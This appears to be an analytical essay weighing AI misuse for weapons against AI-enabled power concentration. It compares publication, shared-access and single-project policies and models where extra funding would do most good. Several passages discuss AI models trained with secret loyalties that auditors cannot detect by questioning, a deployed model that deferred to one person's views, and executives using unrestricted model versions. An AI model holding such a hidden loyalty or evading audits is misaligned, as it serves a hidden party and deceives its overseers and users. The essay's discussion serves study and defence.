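This remedy would come close to extreme power concentration. Bostrom observes that one superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of his hypothesis. He calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", and warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow a better alternative. But he suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, if it replaced a cruder one that governments would otherwise build in a panic.

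Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether surveillance or world government would be good overall, since he deliberately says little about their drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

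We can't settle the question by looking at today's AI. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from it, which is very far from being able to make a bomb from glass and a battery. But AI that greatly accelerated research would bring new discoveries faster, and whoever made a catastrophically dangerous one might not recognise it in time.

### Would widely shared AI stay balanced?

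Herd expects a secure ruler to behave well, but he has another argument for control that could hold even if he is wrong about that. People who favour distribution expect groups with similar AI to keep one another in check, as rival states and parties do now. Herd replies that past balances of power lasted because nobody could quickly invent a new kind of power. AI that can improve itself or design new weapons would remove that limit. Whoever struck first might win, so the most ruthless would have an advantage.

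Defenders would need a defense against every new weapon in advance, and Herd doubts that they would always find one. Where they failed, someone would have to monitor every place where people could build such weapons or run such AI, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as the equipment got smaller. Those doing the monitoring would then hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to prevent.

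One way to prevent misuse is for a few trusted people to have stronger AI than everyone else and use it to police them. Herd points out that the few could use the same advantage to overpower everyone else.

He applies this argument only to future AI that could threaten humanity's existence. He thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer by spreading power, and he would prefer wide distribution until AI poses that threat. So his argument gives little support to restricting current models. He also concedes that encryption might let many parties jointly run a surveillance system that none of them could abuse.

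The argument is also weaker for AI that improves itself than for AI that designs pathogens. Two groups with the same model are not equally able to improve it, because the research takes computing power. A regulator could therefore start by watching a few enormous data centres and leave people's homes alone. But this would get harder. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, a project that needs 100 million chips today would need

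10^8 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1,700

in ten years' time. A terrorist who wants advice about a pathogen needs far less, so watching data centres would do little to stop him.

### How broad does control have to be?

80,000 Hours thinks we could avoid both catastrophe and a benevolent dictatorship through some combination of domestic regulation, international coordination, technical progress on alignment and better tools for reasoning. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to go straight to a world government, but 80,000 Hours does not show that these measures would be enough, and they probably wouldn't be if someone discovered a weapon as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb.

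80,000 Hours also distinguishes a world where power is already concentrated from the process of getting there. Sole control of AI would be such a large prize that powerful people might take reckless risks to win it, or to stop a rival from winning it. For example, a state that expected to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres first. A policy meant to prevent mass killing by terrorists could therefore make a war more likely. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

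Barak accepts some restrictions, but wants them "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". This rule would allow training a model to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but not closing the model to the public because it might someday prove dangerous. Bostrom's point about timing is the main difficulty for the rule. If a danger becomes measurable only shortly before someone exploits it, narrow restrictions will come too late.

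Barak also argues that national security and AI research are the most sensitive uses of AI, so if a model is reliable enough for those, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. He has a point about accidents, which might go unnoticed for longer when a model is used in secret. But the argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an obedient model that works reliably for a loyal officer could also help a terrorist. Public release therefore also requires safeguards that can recognise and stop malicious users.

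Barak thinks detecting attempted misuse can help prevent it. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose by making a bad request if an American model will merely refuse it, but he may not risk it if the attempt could expose his whole operation. This protection works only while the model runs on a company's own computers.

Strict control also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI creates misuse risks, but notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even so, states could enforce these limits to some extent because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. Computer chips are a similar bottleneck for training a leading AI model, but anyone can copy a finished model, and running a copy takes far fewer chips.

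### Three policies compared

The table gives the likely effect of three policies. It compares the first and third with a world in which several companies sell access to their best models but do not publish them.

| Policy | Risk of misuse | Risk of power concentration | What the effects depend on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the strongest models | Higher | Lower | Defences are not yet ready, and rivals and overseers can afford to run the models |
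| Give dangerous capabilities to several vetted institutions | Lower than with publication | Lower than with one holder | The institutions guard their access and can stop one another |
| Put all leading development in one government project | Lower, perhaps only for a time | Higher | Nobody outside the project publishes a similar model, and overseers cannot fully check the project |

Publishing a model's weights removes most ways of catching misuse. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* explains that when people run a model on their own hardware, nobody else can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what they use it for. How much this raises the risk depends on whether attackers lack advice or something else, such as laboratory skill.

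Publishing a model also may not spread power, because a newspaper or an opposition party may not be able to afford the computing resources to run it.

A company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to delay publication when the danger is unclear. To keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, a government could set a release date in advance and let only an independent body postpone it, for stated reasons. National rules would have limited effect, because several of the best open-weight models come from China. Stopping publication everywhere would take an international agreement or a power strong enough to impose a ban on other countries.

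Forethought prefers the second policy for dangerous capabilities. It would share them with auditors, government testing institutes, and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and have several parties monitor their use. Its rules differ by capability:

- Several public bodies should oversee military research, but few people should have access to it.
- People who protect critical systems should get hacking capabilities first, with wider access later.
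- A developer's employees and auditors should share its AI research capabilities, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty that the others cannot detect.
- Most people should have access to AI for planning and strategy.

Project Glasswing and the restricted version of GPT-6 Astra resemble the second rule, although the companies chose the users themselves.

Sharing with several institutions creates more places from which a model could leak, and whether it makes a power grab less likely depends on how well the institutions can resist one another. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of letting terrorists get the model, and a 5 percent chance of having a leader who would use it to seize power. With five independent holders, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises from 2 percent to

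1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent.

If any honest holder can stop a plot, a power grab succeeds only when all five leaders take part:

0.05^5 ≈ 3 in 10 million.

But if the first to strike wins, as Herd fears, one plotter is enough. The chance of a successful power grab is then

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent,

more than four times as high as with a single holder. So the same policy could almost eliminate the danger or make it much worse, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

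The holders must also be independent. If one head of state could dismiss all five leaders, he would in effect be the only holder. 80,000 Hours warns of a milder version, in which government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Institutions could use the model on the developer's computers instead of holding their own copies. That would make leaks less likely, but the developer could cut them off when they most needed access.

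A single government project would concentrate power more than the other two policies. The advantages Forethought lists are less racing between developers, more investment in safety and better protection against theft. But the project would have no competitors to check its work or push it into sharing its best AI. Every ministry and military unit would also depend on the same supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect them all.

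Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it "very unclear" whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of power concentration. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, a very fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world next. The project might hand power back to others, but nobody could force it to.

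A single project might only postpone misuse. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months in most comparisons. If that continued, terrorists could download a model with a dangerous capability within a year of the project developing it, even if the project kept its own models secure. To prevent this, the government would have to stop every other developer in the world from catching up and releasing model weights. A single project would therefore give lasting protection against misuse only if it also concentrated power far beyond one country.

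If a government centralised AI development in a single project, it could still limit that project's power. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt and sell what the project builds, requiring the legislature to approve senior appointments, and giving courts and allied countries a role in oversight. It cites a partial precedent in the Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of the atomic bomb. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

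### Measures that lower both risks

Strong security inside AI companies can reduce the risks of both misuse and power concentration. It makes it harder to steal a model that terrorists could use. But it stops senior executives from secretly using an unrestricted version only if it applies to them too. Forethought proposes recording all use of such versions, requiring several people to approve access, or not training them at all.

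Securing the computer systems of armies, governments and AI developers would hinder terrorists as well as plotters who hope to take over military robots. The people securing these systems could keep a weakness secret and exploit it later, so Forethought wants several people to watch them until they fix it.

Monitoring users needs more care, because a system that looks for terrorists could also look for dissidents. Barak thinks privacy is one of the best protections against totalitarianism, but that immediately deleting every conversation would be risky when AI can help make powerful weapons. He would let AI monitors read conversations, with precise limits on what they may report, strict rules on storage and no access for humans. But whoever writes those limits has power over everyone the monitors watch. Bostrom suggests a partial answer, which he calls structured transparency. The system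 would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each would see only the information it needs. If those parties included courts and the political opposition, a government could not secretly add its critics to the list of targets.

Other defences protect people without restricting access to AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Helen Toner takes a similar view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants governments to prepare during "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

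For biological weapons, those defences include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and cleaning indoor air. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies supply all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. This would concentrate control of one small industry, but it would not give anyone command of an army or a tax office.

Biological defences could also make power concentration less likely by preventing the attacks that lead to emergency rule. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If air filters and early detection stopped an outbreak while it was small, a leader who wanted emergency powers would have a much weaker case. But Bostrom warns that targeted defences cover only some of the weapons people might invent, and may not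 work forever. A government that relied on them would still need to decide, before any attack, which emergency powers it could use if the defences failed and who could take those powers away.

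## Where extra money and people would do more: power concentration or biosecurity

Many governments fund biological defence, but hardly anyone funds work to prevent AI-enabled power grabs. This is the main reason to think the next researcher or million dollars should go to power concentration, even for someone who considers terrorism the greater danger. The argument holds only if the extra work can achieve something, and the people most likely to seize power are often well placed to undo that work.

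### The size of the two fields

In autumn 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who worked on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full-time. The only public grant programme it knew of was worth $4 million, though more private funding was available.

The field has since gained some funding. Until February 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers money, advice and help setting up projects. Longview Philanthropy's more ambitious *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July, offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, in twelve areas, from detecting secret loyalties to overseeing government AI. It also offered separate funding for people who wanted to move into the field. Longview gave no total, but twenty grants of $1 million would come to five times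 the 2025 programme.

Biosecurity is a much larger field than power concentration, though how much larger depends on what we count. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, and cites an estimate of about $130 billion a year for work on disease outbreaks worldwide. Little of this work specifically targets the worst pandemics. Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the guide, once tried to weight spending by its usefulness against global biological catastrophes. He estimated the equivalent of about $1 billion a year, most of it from work with other aims.

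The targeted part of a biosecurity budget can be small. In 2026, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the US federal agency for health emergencies, had about $3.2 billion for research, development and procurement. Its operating plan (ASPR, 2026) set aside $10 million of this, or 0.3 percent, for a programme on "Disease X", meaning a pathogen nobody has yet identified. Stockpiles and vaccine factories would also help against an engineered disease, so the share of the $3.2 billion that helps against one is higher than 0.3 percent, but it is not the whole amount.

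Federal health agencies think they have far too little money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that they want $53.5 billion for the three years from 2027 and would get $20 billion if funding stays flat. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes such figures as assessments of need that do not replace the president's budget request. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would cut the agency's funding by $355 million, to $3.3 billion.

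Private donors focus more on engineered threats. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year for several causes, including society's resilience to AI. OpenAI counts biosecurity as part of that resilience, so some of the money should go to biosecurity.

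### Do courts and newspapers count?

One objection is that power concentration isn't neglected, because courts, journalists and democracy groups have always worked on it. 80,000 Hours accepts that many people work on moderate forms of the problem. Longview Philanthropy says most of its twelve areas already have active research communities, and that many useful checks and balances aren't specific to AI.

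Other funders pay for related work. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* presents research on how a few technology companies are entrenching their control of AI. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* describes the first grants from a $500 million coalition that funds public-interest work on AI. Neither effort is mainly about coups, but a company with less market power would find it harder to dominate a government.

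The objection is partly right. Lewis counted ordinary health work in proportion to how much it helps against extreme pandemics, so a fair comparison should count ordinary democratic work the same way. Suppose courts, newspapers and watchdogs spend $10 billion a year on holding the powerful to account, and each dollar does 1 percent as much against AI-enabled power concentration as a dollar spent on specialists. That would add the equivalent of $100 million to a specialist field that may spend only $10 million, making the total eleven times the specialist spending alone.

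The weight of 1 percent is a guess, and it could fall as AI replaces people. A judge could block the agreement to share immigrants' tax data because officials still obeyed the court, and newspapers learn about abuses from staff who object to them. Courts and newspapers also can't examine a model for a hidden loyalty. The objection is therefore a strong reason against funding another general campaign for clean government, but a weak reason against funding technical audits. Longview asks applicants to address a specific way AI could concentrate power, and discourages proposals about existing inequality or general technology policy.

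### How far the remedies have got

Someone could work on any of the remedies below. The first six are for power concentration and the last four for biological attacks.

| Remedy | Progress so far | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in model specifications | Anthropic tells Claude not to help with illegitimate power grabs, but models in general refuse unevenly | Insiders use a version without the rules |
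| Audits for secret loyalties | Small experiments | Auditors get too little access |
| Internal security | Detailed proposals, including controls on executives | Executives exempt themselves |
| Shared access | Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic chose | The developer withdraws access |
| Several suppliers | The Pentagon could replace Anthropic | The government drops any supplier that refuses an order |
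| Whistleblower protection | Some legal protection for AI company staff | AI replaces the staff |
| DNA synthesis screening | Some suppliers screen orders | Attackers use suppliers that don't |
| Pathogen detection | A British pilot and new American funding | Governments respond too slowly |
| Protective equipment | Good respirators are on sale | Stockpiles are too small |
| Vaccines | Success against Covid | An attacker designs a pathogen to evade them |

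A few more researchers could probably make the quickest difference by working on audits. In 2025, 80,000 Hours described the hidden objectives in existing experiments as very basic and easy to detect. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, says it is already possible to train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that an auditor can't detect just by asking the model questions. The paper also mentions a leading model, already in public use, that consistently checked one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

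Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the threat from secretly loyal AI models as manageable, partly because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody. An auditor could make the same request on behalf of a thousand different people and look for anyone the model treats unusually well. The paper also proposes building reproducible examples of such models and measuring how well existing defences work on them. A small team could do this without a new law or a president's consent.

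Internal security would make a secret loyalty harder to create. The goal in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is that nobody should be able to make unauthorised or secret changes to a model, its training data or the computers that train it. Longview suggests that a company could lodge a hash of each model with an independent registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. An army could then check that it had received the model the auditors examined. But the hash would not reveal a loyalty trained into the model before the company registered it.

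If a government buys AI from several suppliers, its systems are less likely to all be secretly loyal to the same person or group. But the government can also turn to another supplier when one refuses an order, as happened with Anthropic. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects better against a chief executive who is plotting to seize power than against a president who is doing so.

The legal measures adopted so far mostly address dangers other than power concentration. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks by deaths, injuries and property damage. An employee who discovered a plan for a bloodless coup might have to rely on other laws. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an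 external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could look for secret loyalties, but the accord provides checks on companies, and a head of state could also plot a coup.

Biosecurity has more remedies that money could buy. 80,000 Hours' guide to pandemics describes reusable respirators that typically filter out 99 percent of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. Blueprint Biosecurity has estimated that maintaining enough of them for the world's essential workers for 20 years would cost about $50 billion. For detection, Britain is testing mSCAPE, a system that analyses data from diagnostic laboratories across the country, and the American budget for 2026 includes money to develop a "Biothreat Radar".

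80,000 Hours also finds much less disagreement about what to do in biosecurity than in AI safety, and knows of several measures very likely to reduce catastrophic risk. DNA screening is less reliable than respirators, because researchers have found ways past it and most suppliers in the MIT study filled the dangerous order. But AI safeguards may be easier to undo than biosecurity measures, because a president might be able to order an AI supplier to remove them, while a terrorist has no such power over a hospital's respirators.

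### What the next million dollars would do

Neglectedness can make up for weaker remedies, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose the good G that a field does grows with the logarithm of its resources R:

G = a × ln(R).

Here a combines the expected loss from the problem with its tractability, so a larger danger or better remedies mean a larger a. Under this assumption, doubling a field's resources always adds the same amount of good, whether it starts with $10 million or $10 billion. The good done by one more dollar is the derivative,

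dG/dR = a/R.

Let C again stand for power concentration and M for mass-casualty misuse. The next dollar does more good on power concentration if

a(C)/R(C) > a(M)/R(M),

which rearranges to

a(C)/a(M) > R(C)/R(M).

So if work on power concentration has 1 percent of the resources that biosecurity has, extra resources would do equal good in either field when a(C) is 1 percent of a(M), as in Hadshar's comparison with extinction.

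A reasonable guess at the size of the specialist field in 2025 is forty people at $250,000 each, or $10 million a year. The table shows how the break-even point depends on what we compare with that spending.

| What counts as biosecurity | Yearly spending | Break-even value of a(C) ÷ a(M) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving's expected grants alone | $100 million | 10% |
| Spending weighted by use against extreme risks | $1 billion | 1% |
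| American biodefence | $27 billion | 0.04% |
| Work on outbreaks worldwide | $130 billion | 0.008% |

The last two rows make power concentration look far more neglected than it is, because they count all spending on ordinary disease as spending on extreme attacks. The first row counts only one donor. The second row is the most useful, but it compares Lewis's broad count for biosecurity with a narrow one for power concentration. If we add the equivalent of $100 million from courts and newspapers to the power concentration count, the break-even point rises from 1 percent to 11 percent.

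Even at 11 percent, the case for working on power concentration looks strong to anyone who thinks the two dangers are of similar size. 80,000 Hours cites a forecasting tournament in which forecasters and specialists gave median estimates of 4 to 10 percent for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Davidson guessed that the chance of a coup in the United States was 10 percent. These are very different events, and the pathogen estimates include accidents and use by states, but the figures don't suggest that either danger is a hundred times more likely than the other.

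The advantage could shrink quickly as money arrives. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. If 1 percent of $20 billion went to power concentration over four years, the specialist field would gain $50 million a year. That would make it six times its 2025 size, and the next dollar would do a sixth as much good.

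The same post says that most of this money is unspent because very few people can find and vet projects. The post comes from a team that is hiring such people, so it has some reason to stress the shortage. But 80,000 Hours also says there are few jobs working directly on power concentration, so the field may need founders and grantmakers more than donations. Biosecurity has more use for money alone, because a stockpile of respirators costs billions regardless of who manages it.

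The logarithm itself may be wrong for such a small field. It implies that, if a were the same for both problems, raising spending on power concentration from $10 million to $20 million would do as much good as raising biosecurity spending from $1 billion to $2 billion. That is believable if the first researchers can find cheap remedies that work, but much less so if a remedy does nothing until every major AI supplier adopts it, because the first $10 million might then achieve nothing.

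### If the remedies don't work

Suppose the two dangers have equal expected losses, and remedies for power concentration are a tenth as tractable as those for misuse when they work. With 1 percent of the resources, the next dollar for power concentration then does

0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10

times as much good as a dollar for biosecurity. Now let r be the probability that the remedies work at all. The advantage becomes 10r, so power concentration comes out ahead only if r is above 10 percent.

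We have good reason to worry that r is low. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A company can promise to record its chief executive's use of AI and later stop recording it. A legislature can require several officers to approve an order and then lose the power to enforce the rule. These failures are also likely to happen together, because a leader strong enough to remove one safeguard can probably remove others. Having ten safeguards may protect us little better than having one if they all depend on the same court.

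One reason for optimism, according to 80,000 Hours, is that most powerful people would lose if a rival took everything. A chief executive who dislikes audits may still want his competitors audited. Safeguards are therefore more likely to last if they are adopted before anyone knows who will be ahead than if they are aimed at an existing leader. This favours early work, and Longview thinks some hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years.

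### Work that makes things worse

Failed work wastes money, but some work could also increase the danger. Let b be the probability that a project backfires and does as much harm as a success would have done good. The advantage in the last example becomes

10 × (r − b).

If r is 30 percent and b is 10 percent, a dollar for power concentration still does twice as much good as a dollar for biosecurity. If r is 15 percent and b stays at 10 percent, it does half as much good as a dollar for biosecurity. If b is larger than r, the work is harmful on average, and the harm is greater because the field is neglected. One clumsy project has more influence in a field of forty people than in a field of forty thousand.

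Publicity could do harm by giving ambitious people ideas, or by starting the scramble for power that 80,000 Hours fears. To see how fear alone could start one, imagine a faction that would rather nobody seized power. Let π be its estimate of the chance that a rival will do so, L its loss if that happens, and c the cost of seizing power first. It strikes first if

πL > c.

If L is ten times c, the faction does not act as long as it thinks the chance is below 10 percent. A campaign that raises the faction's estimate from 5 to 15 percent could start the struggle it was meant to prevent, even if the rival had no such plan.

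Longview warns that tools for protecting a model from tampering, such as logs of its training and controls on who can change it, could also give a state control over how companies train their models. It wants applicants to explain how others could misuse their work. It also refuses to fund partisan projects, which seems wise, because a party that sees a safeguard as aimed at its leader will probably remove it after it next wins an election.

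Biosecurity has similar problems. Researchers who search for unknown biological dangers may find one that a terrorist could use, and 80,000 Hours says they need good judgement about what to publish. But publicity has sometimes helped. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life and might evade our immune systems. Many of the people who had been working towards such bacteria joined the warning. They had little to gain from a catastrophe, so learning of the danger was enough to change their minds. Learning that AI could help him take over a country may instead encourage a would-be dictator to try.

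80,000 Hours suggests choosing work that power-seekers would find hard to use, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed studies of how a coup might succeed. It also prefers "power concentration" to "power grabs" because the first sounds less hostile. It advises most people only to bear the risk in mind, but the next well-chosen researcher could still be very valuable, because a field can badly need a few more careful people and still be harmed by an influx of careless ones.

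Personal fit may matter more than any of these ratios. 80,000 Hours says someone with a background in biology could do more good in biosecurity even if the risks there are lower and the field is less neglected. A security engineer at an AI company or a lawyer who drafts government contracts could work on power concentration in ways a virologist could not.

The cheapest useful step for donors may be to measure r. A few million dollars would pay several teams to hide loyalties in models and several others, with different amounts of access to the models, to look for them. If the auditors usually failed even with full access, donors would have a good reason to give the next $100 million to respirators instead.
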